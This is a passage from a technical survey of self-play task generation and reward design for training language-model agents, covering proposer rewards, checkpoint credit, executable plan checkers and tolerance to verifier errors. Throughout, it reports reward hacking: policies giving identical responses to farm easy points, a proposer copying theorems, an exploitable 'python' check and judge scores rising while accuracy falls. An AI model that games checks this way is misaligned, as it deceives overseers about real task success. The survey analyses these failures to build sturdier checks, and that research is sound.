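A program keeps the task only if the example solution passes the checking function and all three failure cases fail it. If the function tested only "A on B", the second failure case would pass and the program would discard the task. The program doesn't check the instruction, which is the only part that isn't code. If the instruction mistakenly read "Put A on C", the other three parts would still be consistent and the program would keep the task.

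Zhou and colleagues used a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to write 800 tasks. They then trained the same model on its own successful attempts. Its average success rate in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5% without help from a stronger model. Web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, accounts for over 60% of that improvement. On airline bookings, it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

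The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Who invents the task | Evidence that it is solvable | What checks an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | Alice, by acting | Alice reached the state | comparison with that state |
| Absolute Zero | the same model as the solver | the program ran | Python |
| R-Zero | a separately trained copy | none | the solver's majority answer |
| Self-Challenging agents | a fixed model, after trying the tools | the example solution passes | the proposer's checking function |

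### What to reward the proposer for

Language models that are not trained to propose tasks often propose unimaginative ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), an agent left to choose its own tasks wrote several programs to check for square numbers. Training the proposer can also improve the solver. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter solver's mathematics average was 4.9 points higher with questions from a trained proposer than with questions from an untrained one. For a solver twice the size, the difference was only 1.6 points.

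Most proposer rewards depend on the solve rate p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero sets the reward to 1 − p, or to zero if the attempts all succeed or all fail. R-Zero uses 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when p is one half, and subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Since R-Zero has no correct answers, its p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

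The next table gives both rewards at three solve rates. The last column is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn from a pass-or-fail reward.

| Solve rate p | One minus p | Highest at one half | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 66% |

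The two formulas differ less on hard tasks than they appear to, because the proposer's reward is calculated from a handful of attempts rather than the true solve rate, p. At p = 0.05, eight attempts all fail about 66% of the time, and Absolute Zero's rule then gives no reward. Its average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.29 at this solve rate instead of 0.95. That average is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26, while the other formula's reward is highest at 0.5.

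Neither formula distinguishes useful tasks from useless ones with the same solve rate. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes this objection to R-Zero's reward, which measures only how uncertain the solver is. A badly worded question can earn the maximum reward if it splits the solver's answers evenly. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for disagreement among several variants of the solver, but bad wording can also cause disagreement.

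*CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates whether a task would move the solver in a useful direction. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on the new task, where the loss is high if the model finds a verified solution improbable. Let g_ref be the same gradient for a set of reference tasks. A small training step of size η on the new task lowers the loss on the reference tasks by approximately

η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩.

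This inner product also grows with the length of g, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which depends only on their directions.

In Absolute Zero's coding set-up, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The mathematics gain is less certain because CompassPlay's own runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A single run in which the proposer received no reward of its own scored 48.0 on mathematics, slightly above the 47.7 for the difficulty reward. The method still used some reference solutions, since its reference tasks were 32 mathematics problems with known answers. In an experiment on formal proofs, the solver's own proofs replaced the known answers, but the proposer learned to copy the theorems in its prompt until a novelty factor discouraged copying.

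All these rewards need several solver attempts for each proposed task, and in software repair a single attempt can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace these attempts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen language model's internal activations while that model processes the task. The probe predicts whether the task falls in a target range, such as one to three successes in eight attempts. They need real attempts only once, to label the probe's training data. For software repair, this data came from 1,757 proposals, with three attempts at each valid one.

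With the probe as its reward, the proposer roughly doubled the share of its tasks in the target range, from 10.1% to 20.0% for a small coding solver and from 9.8% to 19.6% for software repair. Wolf and colleagues confirmed these figures with real attempts at the tasks. However, tasks of the right difficulty don't guarantee a better solver. A probe is also specific to the solver that supplied its labels, so it will become outdated if that solver keeps training.

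### Explorer-Zero

In a long task, even a good proposer can't tell from the first observation which goals are reachable. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, therefore let the proposer act before it writes anything final, and save states along the way to check the solver's progress. One task goes through these steps:

1. The proposer explores from a starting state s₀. When it has found something worth doing, it declares a candidate task.
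2. It tries to carry out that task. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it can declare a subtask, and the program saves the current state as a checkpoint.
3. It submits the final wording of the task, and the program saves the final state.
4. The environment returns to s₀. The solver sees the wording but neither the proposer's actions nor the saved states.

In one example from ALFWorld, the household simulation, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and declared the subtask "Cool a plate". It then put the plate back. The finished task had two parts, with one checkpoint between them. In the first round of training, the proposer had only put a spoon in a drawer.

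The program compares states by what has changed since s₀. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld it compares types of object, so it treats all apples as the same. AppWorld is a set of simulated apps for things like music and payments, which the agent controls by writing code. There the program compares only apps that the proposer changed and that the task mentions. Some subtasks, such as looking up an address, change nothing. For these the program records the request and the answer, and the solver must reproduce both.

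A data gate then removes unsuitable tasks. It requires a final description, rejects duplicate subtasks, and checks that every app or object in the description appeared in the proposer's attempt. It doesn't check whether a subtask matters. In one AppWorld example, the proposer broke its instructions by declaring login as a subtask, and the task still passed.

The reward for a valid proposal is

R_proposer = (1 − |2p − 1|) + 0.3K + 0.3A.

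Here p is the share of eight solver attempts that end in the saved final state, K is the number of distinct subtasks, and A is the number of kinds of action that the proposer used (in AppWorld, the number of apps). Invalid proposals get 0. A proposal with one subtask and five kinds of action gets 1.8 from the two bonuses, while difficulty contributes at most 1. A task that the solver always fails can therefore score higher than a plain one of ideal difficulty.

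The solver's reward is

- R_solver = 1, if the attempt ends in the saved final state;
- R_solver = (checkpoints reached) / K, otherwise, or 0 if there are no checkpoints.

A checkpoint counts if the solver passes through a matching state at any time, even if it later undoes the work. In a task with a single checkpoint, a solver that cools the plate and then leaves it on the floor therefore gets the same reward of 1 as a solver that finishes the job. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that failed attempts can earn the full reward this way. Counting the final state as one more checkpoint would remove the problem.

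The following table gives success rates in per cent. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld results are for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the AppWorld results are for one with 30 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging agents | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
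| RL on human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then RL on human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

(These numbers aren't comparable with those for State2State, where the untrained model of the same size started from much higher scores.)

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of training on human-written tasks, whose data had taken five months to create. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. The gaps were clearer in the other two environments, at 10.6 and 6.7 points. Explorer-Zero also relies on people to build the simulated worlds and write the rules for comparing states.

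Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks gave the best result everywhere, with an especially large gain of 13.6 points on ScienceWorld. Part of that gain may come from longer training, because the combined run had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their method (the ALFWorld figures here come from a different set of test tasks):

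| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot proposer | 59.29 | 4.80 | 29.46 |
| Interactive proposer | 65.71 | 24.70 | 45.83 |
| Interactive proposer with subtasks | 84.29 | 42.92 | 59.67 |

The one-shot proposer writes a task from a description of the environment, without acting in it. Training on these tasks left the solver slightly worse on ScienceWorld than no training. Letting the proposer act helped everywhere, but it changed two things at once. The tasks came from real experience, and the check used a state the proposer had reached instead of the solver's most common final state.

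The last row has a similar problem, because declaring subtasks changes both which tasks the proposer invents and how finely the reward measures the solver's progress. The extra 14 to 19 points are the combined effect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of partial credit. That would require training two solvers on the same tasks, one with checkpoints and one without. On AppWorld, subtasks made little difference on simple tasks but a large difference on the most complicated ones, which is some indirect evidence in favour of partial credit.

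### Partial credit when every attempt fails

The case for checkpoints also rests on a calculation. With a pass-or-fail reward, the probability that all G attempts in a group get the same reward, and so give GRPO no signal, is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is about 66% (0.95⁸), almost all of it from groups in which every attempt fails. Larger groups help but require many more attempts. Liu and colleagues calculate that a solver with a 1% success rate fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time and all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Reducing this to below 5% would take 299 attempts per task.

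Checkpoints can separate the failures from one another. Let qⱼ be the probability that a failed attempt reaches exactly j checkpoints. If all G attempts fail, they still receive identical rewards with probability

q₀ᴳ + q₁ᴳ + … + q_Kᴳ.

Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and 70% of failed attempts reach neither while 30% reach one. Then only 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, or about 6%, of the all-failed groups remain without a signal. Overall, the share of groups without a signal drops from 66% to 4%. The benefit depends on how much the failures vary. With eight attempts, most all-failed groups regain a signal unless more than about 92% of failures reach the same number of checkpoints. If the solver never reaches the first checkpoint, partial credit provides no signal.

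Partial credit can also give a stronger signal than its name suggests. If two of eight failed attempts each reach one of two checkpoints, they get a reward of 0.5 each and the other six get 0. In GRPO, those two attempts then have an advantage of +1.73, the same as two complete successes among six total failures would have. Completing half the plan therefore counts as much as completing all of it, as long as no attempt in the group does better. This is useful if the checkpoint lies on the way to the goal, but harmful if the solver reached it in a way that makes the rest harder.

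Checkpoints may also favour solvers that work in the same order as the proposer. If the proposer puts A on B first, the saved state has C and D still on the table. A solver that starts by putting C on D never passes through that state. It still gets full marks if it finishes, but if it fails halfway, it gets no credit under a strict comparison with the saved state, even though its tower is just as good.

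### Running the two roles

Most of these systems train the proposer and solver in turns, keeping one fixed while the other trains. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) alternates five proposer steps with ten solver steps, because a single step hardly changes what the solver can do. Explorer-Zero uses longer turns of 25 steps each in ALFWorld. There, a proposer step takes about 500 seconds, compared with 200 for a solver step, because each proposal needs its own exploration and eight solver attempts.

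A fixed proposer, as in Self-Challenging agents, avoids this extra compute, and a person can inspect all the tasks before training begins. Its tasks don't adapt as the solver improves, though, so it suits a single round of training better than a long run. A trained proposer makes more sense when the solver still has a lot to learn and each attempt takes little compute.

The choice also depends on the environment. If it can save, restore and compare states, the proposer's own attempt can both prove that a task is solvable and provide the check. If it only offers tools and a database, the four-part format is a reasonable alternative, as long as someone compares a sample of the instructions with their checking functions. If there is no way to run a task, the remaining options are majority answers or a learned judge. *J-Zero* (2026) trains such a judge alongside the other two roles.

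Anyone using this method for planning also has to decide whether the solver should try to beat the proposer's plan or only match its result. Explorer-Zero's reward does not depend on the number of steps, so a solver that wanders around before cooling the plate still gets the full reward. Bob's original reward included a penalty for every step. When short plans matter, a small penalty of this kind is worth restoring, and the length of the proposer's plan gives a first estimate of how many steps are enough.

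## Rewarding plans that pass an executable check

A proposer that invents tasks must supply a way to check each one. For many planning problems, a check already exists or is easy to write because the domain has known rules. An executable check is a program that decides whether a plan works, based on those rules or on the state the plan produces. Its result can serve as the reward in GRPO.

### Stepping through the four-block plan

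For the four blocks, the checker keeps a list of the facts that currently hold. For each action, it checks whether the list contains all the preconditions and, if so, updates the list with the action's effects.

| Action | Preconditions | Met? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty | yes | hand holds A |
| stack A on B | hand holds A, B clear | yes | A on B, hand empty |
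| pick up C | C clear, C on table, hand empty | yes | A on B, hand holds C |
| stack C on D | hand holds C, D clear | yes | A on B, C on D, hand empty |

The checker then looks for the two goal facts, "A on B" and "C on D", finds both and accepts the plan.

Suppose the policy omits the first action and writes "stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on D". Stacking A requires the hand to be holding A, but the hand is empty, so the checker rejects the plan at its first step, even though the other two actions would have worked. VAL also reports the first action whose preconditions fail, according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026).

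A checker also has to parse the plan. *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark in plain language, replaces a badly formatted action with the legal action whose spelling is closest. This is reasonable in a test, where a typing error shouldn't count as a planning error, but risky in training. "Stack A on E" is one letter away from "stack A on B", so a policy could earn full reward for a plan that names a block that doesn't exist.

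### What each kind of check can miss

VAL checks a plan against a domain file and a task file, but it does not check whether those files are correct. If the domain file omits the rule that a block must be clear before the hand lifts it, VAL will accept plans that pull blocks out from under others. It also does not check for anything the user wanted but left out of the goal.

Without such files, a simulator can carry out the actions and a program can test the resulting state. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent project that trains agents to operate desktop software, uses these tests. The relevant facts may be in a document, a database, an application's settings or the operating system, and a test covers only the places its author thought of. An agent that writes the correct report but deletes the folder next to it may still pass.

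For schedules and trips, the check is usually a list of constraints. In the TravelPlanner benchmark, an agent uses search tools and nearly four million travel records to produce an itinerary. A checker then tests whether the itinerary follows common-sense rules, such as having no overlapping journeys, and meets the user's requirements, such as a budget. It doesn't measure how enjoyable the trip would be.

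The constraint checker also needs the itinerary in a structured form. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert the itinerary, which can introduce errors. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) required the agent to write the structured form itself and gave no reward if it didn't.

### Choosing the reward

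The simplest reward is 1 for a valid plan and 0 for anything else. It is hard to earn without doing the task, so it suits a policy that already succeeds fairly often. But it gives no signal if every rollout in a group fails.

Partial credit can help in that case, as Explorer-Zero's checkpoints do. An obvious score for symbolic plans, the share of goal facts that hold at the end, can reward steps that get in the way. If the goal is "A on B and B on C", stacking A on B first earns half the credit, but the agent must undo it before it can move B. Scoring the share of actions that can be executed is worse, since an agent can get full credit by repeatedly picking up B and putting it down.

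*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from TravelPlanner in which the original scoring counted hard constraints only after a plan had met all the easy ones. The score rose steadily during training, but the policy had learned to earn the easy points by giving the same response to every query. The researchers changed the scoring so that each hard constraint counts once its corresponding easy one is met.

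Another safeguard is to keep partial credit small. *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents in business software, awards up to 25 points for meeting constraints, 60 for how close the plan is to optimal and 15 for good record-keeping. The other 75 points are available only if the plan meets every constraint. A plan that breaks one constraint in ten therefore gets 22.5 points, however good it is otherwise.

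Penalizing illegal actions makes sense when errors are harmful or hinder the rest of the attempt. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) subtracts 1 from the reward of any attempt with a failed tool call. However, an empty plan avoids the penalty because it contains no illegal actions. Suppose that six of eight rollouts try the task but make an illegal move and get −1, while the other two give an empty plan and get 0. GRPO gives the empty plans an advantage of +1.73, so training makes them more likely.

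A reasonable way to favor short plans is to give a valid plan of n actions a reward of 1 − 0.01n and an invalid plan 0. If all eight rollouts are valid, four with four actions and four with six, their rewards are 0.96 and 0.94. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the plans had failed. This is useful because a pass-or-fail reward would give no signal for this group. But if the deduction also applied to invalid plans, a group of eight failures would teach the policy to fail in fewer actions.

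Rewarding only optimal plans requires knowing the shortest plan, while deducting from the reward for each action does not. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes VAL for ordinary tasks, but runs a solver to find the lowest plan cost when cost matters.

### Training against a travel checker

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 language models on 180 TravelPlanner queries, using GRPO with eight rollouts per query and no example plans. Their reward was

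r = S · (λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P).

S is 1 if the itinerary has the required format and 0 otherwise. The itinerary meets a share c of the common-sense rules and a share h of the user requirements. C is 1 if it meets every common-sense rule, H is 1 if it meets every user requirement, and P is 1 if it meets all of both; otherwise each is 0. If all five weights are 1, a plan that meets every common-sense rule but only three of four user requirements scores 2.75 out of 5. If λ₅ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the same plan scores 0.

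Zhu and colleagues point out that all these settings have the same optimal policy, since a complete plan always scores highest. That holds for a policy that can find a complete plan every time, but a weaker policy may have to choose between a safe, incomplete plan worth 2.75 and a gamble with a 40% chance of a complete plan worth 5 and otherwise nothing. The safe plan scores higher on average, but a pass-or-fail reward favours the gamble because an incomplete plan earns nothing.

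Wu and colleagues tested nearly the same rewards on smaller Qwen2.5 models, but first trained the models to imitate successful plans from a stronger model. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test queries for which the itinerary met every constraint. "By category" means only C, H and P count, and "staged" means the reward becomes stricter during training.

| Model | Before RL | Graded | By category | Pass or fail | Staged |
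|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Zhu and colleagues | 0.0 | 39.9 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| 32B, Zhu and colleagues | 0.6 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| 1.5B, Wu and colleagues | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3B, Wu and colleagues | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7B, Wu and colleagues | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

The choice of reward had a large effect on the 8B model. All five of its runs collapsed under the pass-or-fail reward, and three of five collapsed under the category reward. For the 32B model, the differences between rewards were within the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones from graded rewards, but most of the differences they report are only a few points.

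With longer training on the graded reward, the 8B and 32B models reached 56.4% and 56.9%. GPT-5, then a leading model, scored 21.2% without such training. But Zhu and colleagues mention a system that translates queries for an external solver and gets 93.9% right. If the constraints can be written for a solver, training a policy may be unnecessary.

### Getting the first successes

The 8B model's failure is an example of the cold-start problem, in which a policy that never passes gives training nothing to reinforce. Before training, the 8B model never delivered an itinerary. The 32B model passed 0.6% of the time, so about one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from. Even the 1.5B model did well with a pass-or-fail reward once imitation had raised its success rate to 6.9%. The two studies used different model families, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it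 suggests that the starting success rate matters more than the model's size.

Besides graded rewards and easier tasks, a third remedy is to use the check itself to collect a first set of good plans. Wu and colleagues built queries from travel options they had confirmed to be feasible, had a stronger model attempt 5,000 of them, and kept 1,198 attempts that satisfied every constraint. These plans serve as a kind of reference solution, although no expert or planning solver wrote them.

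Some systems use the check only to filter training runs. *Training the Orchestrator* trains a small model to choose which repair program to run next on a faulty PDDL description. The model imitates only runs that ended in a plan that VAL accepted, and VAL's verdict is not part of the training loss. This avoids sparse rewards but requires a teacher that sometimes succeeds.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TGPO*, instead repair failed attempts during training. Their policy divides a household instruction into subgoals, and a symbolic planner finds the actions for each. The reward is

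R = R_feas · R_comp,

where R_feas is 1 if the planner can solve every subgoal and 0 otherwise, and R_comp measures from 0 to 1 how well the result fulfils the instruction. When an attempt scores badly, another model corrects its list of steps, and the policy writes new subgoals from the corrected list. Both versions enter the same GRPO group, so the group may contain a success even if every original attempt failed.

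The untrained 7B model solved none of the generated household tasks. Training it to imitate plans that had passed the checks raised its success rate to 38.1% on tasks with vague instructions. Adding GRPO raised this to 51.1%, and GRPO with corrections reached 70.2%. On long tasks with explicit instructions, the corrections added only 1.3 points. A language model judged completion on both sets of tasks, so the large gain on vague ones may partly reflect plans that fit the judge's biases. On BEHAVIOR-1K, where a simulator tests an explicit goal, the gain was 3.2 points. The instructions there are also explicit, so it is hard to tell whether the gain was smaller because of the instructions or because a simulator replaced the judge.

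### PlanningBench and well-defined best solutions

PlanningBench generates its problems from a catalogue of more than 30 task types, including timetables, staff rosters and delivery routes. For each problem, a program draws one to three basic constraints, such as a capacity limit, at most two of medium difficulty, such as fairness, and at most one hard one, such as recognising that no plan exists. A language model turns these into a problem with a checklist, a second model tries to solve it, and a third checks the attempt. If the attempt passes, the program draws again with more weight on the harder constraints.

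The checks are automatic but not strictly executable. In the benchmark's evaluation, a language model compares each plan with the checklist and can make mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of these problems with GRPO. The model's average rate of complete success rose from 28.9% to 46.9% on TravelPlanner and from 50.9% to 58.4% on ChinaTravel, another travel benchmark. Training on a similar number of problems written from scratch by annotators raised the rates to only 33.9% and 52.4%. The TravelPlanner figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, where an untrained model of similar size scored 0.6%.

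Problems with a well-defined best solution also gave steadier rewards. During training on these problems, the share that every rollout failed fell fastest, and the share that every rollout solved rose more consistently, whereas it stayed low with looser problems.

A roster illustrates the likely reason. If the task is to "share the work fairly", eight different rosters may each meet four of five requirements. If they all get the same score, GRPO has no signal to learn from, and if their scores differ slightly, the differences may reflect inconsistent grading more than the quality of the rosters. If the task is instead to minimise the largest gap in hours between two employees, and the smallest possible gap is two hours, only rosters that achieve that gap while satisfying every constraint get full marks. Satisfying most of the constraints is much easier than satisfying all of them. GPT-5.4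 at medium effort met 90.0% of PlanningBench's checklist items but completed only 58.1% of its problems.

The drawback is that the checklist must contain the best value. Although this is a number rather than a plan, someone still has to find it, and a wrong number would penalise correct plans. The evidence also comes from a single model, and Zhao and colleagues say more systematic experiments are needed.

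### Testing the check before training

A check is a program, so it can have bugs, and training will reinforce behavior that passes because of them. For example, a check that accepts the starting state rewards the policy for doing nothing. *UI-Mate* therefore requires every check to reject the starting state and accept a known finished state, much like the filter in Self-Challenging agents.

Passing both tests isn't enough, since a check might recognise only the one finished state its author had in mind. UI-Mate adds two probes. One changes a finished state into a plausible but wrong one, which the check should reject. The other reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, which the check should accept. For the four blocks, the tests could be:

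| State | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| all blocks on the table | reject |
| A on B, C on D, with B and D on the table | accept |
| B on A, C on D | reject |
| one tower with A on B, B on C and C on D | accept |

The last state satisfies both goal facts, but a check that compares the whole state with the usual two towers would reject it.

If a check fails a probe, UI-Mate repairs it and reruns all the tests. A repair can easily fix one error and introduce another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of software tests that language models had written to close loopholes. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

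After these tests, it helps to have people label a sample of real attempts to measure how often the check accepts plans that don't work and how often it rejects plans that do. The balance between these errors varies a lot from check to check. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

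### How much error training can tolerate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates into Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of correct attempts that the check accepts and FPR the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. For the language-model checker, J = 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.502. A perfect check has J = 1, and one that accepts attempts at random has J = 0.

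With a reward of 1 or 0, J is also the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect attempts, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group. In a simplified model of the training, Rad and colleagues find that the probability p of an incorrect attempt changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, errors die out. If it is negative, they take over. The formula also contains the cold-start problem, because at p = 1 the rate is zero.

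Training on a checker's rewards can work even when most of them go to incorrect attempts. If 5% of attempts are correct, only about 12% of those the language-model checker accepts are correct. But a correct attempt is still two and a half times as likely as an incorrect one to be rewarded.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code while adding artificial errors to the check, and learning reversed where J changed sign, as their theory predicts. The theory also predicts that errors only slow training and don't affect where it ends. But real training stops at some point, so errors can still lower the final score. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean check.

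Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used programming tasks and found that training tolerated many wrong verdicts. When they inverted every verdict in 20% of rollout groups, an 8-billion-parameter model finished within one point of its score without inversions, though the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30%, it finished within about two points.

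Inverting every reward in a group is an especially mild error. It turns each advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q)A. At q = 0.2, this leaves 60% of the signal, still pointing in the right direction. Errors in individual rollouts instead change which attempts in a group look best. At a 10% error rate, they reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group inversions reduced it to 0.891. Some of these settings had only two runs.

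Plesner and colleagues also replaced the executed tests with language models that predicted the results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, so a low rate of false rejections doesn't make a check safe.

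The artificial errors in the main experiments also changed each time a problem came up, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit them as it could a real bug that stays in the same place. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier reports of robustness relied on supposedly wrong labels that were often right. With labels that were actually wrong, several proposed corrections did no better than ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the conflict by separating random errors from those that a policy can learn to trigger. In one controlled experiment, a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

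A count made before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If it accepted 80% of correct answers from both, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. The labelled sample therefore needs new attempts from the current policy at intervals during training.

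## Rewarding agreement and confidence

An executable check needs rules to run or a final state to inspect. Some tasks, such as planning a week's meals or a house move, offer neither. Training can then use intrinsic rewards, such as agreement between rollouts or the policy's confidence in its own tokens. These rewards can help only if agreement or confidence tends to accompany correct plans.

### Majority vote and self-certainty

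For the majority-vote reward, a program extracts the final answer from each rollout in the group. The reward for rollout y is

r(y) = 1 if its answer is the most common one in the group, and 0 otherwise.

Self-certainty measures how far the policy is from guessing:

r(y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the rollout, πₜ is the policy's probability distribution for the token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51, and a 99–1 split scores 1.61.

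Self-certainty works for plans of any form because there is nothing to extract or compare. But agreement seems to be the better guide to correctness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such scores in *ETS* and found that the majority vote came closest to the true reward. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming, but not planning.

### What to vote on

Voting suits short answers because two correct answers to a sum look the same. Two correct plans often don't. Suppose that eight rollouts for the four-block problem turn out like this:

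| Rollouts | Plan | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | put A on B, then C on D | A on B, C on D |
| 2 | put C on D, then A on B | A on B, C on D |
| 3 | put A on B, then stop | only A on B |
| 1 | put B on A, then C on D | B on A, C on D |

In a vote on the text of the plans, the incomplete plan wins with three votes because the four valid rollouts split evenly between two equally good plans. All four then get a reward of 0. In a vote on final states, the valid rollouts win four to three.

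However, working out the final state requires either the rules or a real environment. With the rules and a formal goal, a program can check the plan directly, so voting is unnecessary. Voting on final states makes most sense when the agent can act but the goal is stated only in words, such as "tidy the kitchen". Liu and colleagues used voting this way in their self-play baseline, where the proposer wrote tasks without acting.

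A final state also doesn't show how the agent got there. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (Ni, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a video-generating model drew a figure walking through a maze with holes in the floor. The untrained model reached the goal in 92.4% of its attempts, but only 59.1% were valid, meaning they had no falls into holes and no jumps. A vote on the final square would have rewarded most of the invalid attempts too, so Ni and colleagues based the vote on the sequence of squares.

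If nothing can run the plan, the vote needs a canonical form, which is a standard way of writing plans that makes equivalent ones identical. For the four blocks, a program could put moves that don't affect each other in alphabetical order. For a trip, it could keep only the cities, dates and total cost. A coarser form produces more agreement but leaves out more of the plan.

Without such a form, long outputs hardly ever match. In another of Ni and colleagues' tasks, the model coloured in the part of a photograph that a phrase described. Voting on whole coloured areas scored only 0.012 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap, because two areas were almost never identical. Voting on each pixel separately scored 0.497. Voting piece by piece is riskier for plans, because the popular pieces may not fit together. For example, "pick up A" and "pick up C" may both be popular opening moves even though one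 hand can't do both.

He and colleagues also describe a softer vote, which groups answers by meaning and gives each rollout a reward equal to its group's share of the rollouts. In the table above, each valid plan would get 0.5 and each incomplete one 0.375. A close second still gets a reward, though the largest group gets the most.

### Rephrased tasks and reconstructed goals

Some mistakes depend on how a task is worded. The Co-Reward method has the policy answer both the original task and a rephrased version, and gives a rollout one point for each majority answer it matches. For example, "A on B and C on D" might become "B should end up under A, and D under C". If the model confuses above and below in only one version, the two majority answers differ and no rollout gets both points.

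Neither vote filters out mistakes that don't depend on wording. *Dual Consensus* (2026) found that rephrasing did no better than plain voting on a standard set of mathematics problems. Plain voting reached 78.3%, and the paper's own two-stage vote reached 79.2%.

In a reconstruction check, a second model sees only the plan and writes down the goal it appears to serve. The reward is the similarity between this goal and the original one. The following table shows how this check would score three plans for the four blocks.

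| Plan | Reconstructed goal | Matches the original? | Valid plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up A, stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on D | A on B, C on D | yes | yes |
| pick up A, stack A on B | A on B | no | no |
| stack A on B, stack C on D | A on B, C on D | yes | no |

The check rejects the incomplete plan but accepts the last one, which can't be executed because the hand never picks anything up. A policy could also earn the reward by copying the goal into its plan.

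Reconstruction is therefore better suited to agents that have already carried out their actions, since those actions must have been possible. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) applies it to search agents and tries to recover the user's question from the record of searches and results. *Iron* (2026) infers the user's intention from an agent's steps and rewards a match with the original instruction. Neither method needs human labels. He and colleagues count reconstruction as an external reward because the original text stays the same when the policy changes, whereas a majority vote can change with the policy.

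### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues worked out what a majority-vote reward does to the answers for a single task. Let p be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. Training looks for a new policy π′ that earns a high reward but stays close to the current policy π, by maximising

average reward − β · KL(π′ ‖ π).

The regularisation strength β sets the price of moving away from π. This problem has a known exact solution,

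π′(y) = π(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else. The weight of the majority answer therefore grows from p to p · e^(1/β), while the weight of all other answers stays at 1 − p. Dividing by the total gives the new share:

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

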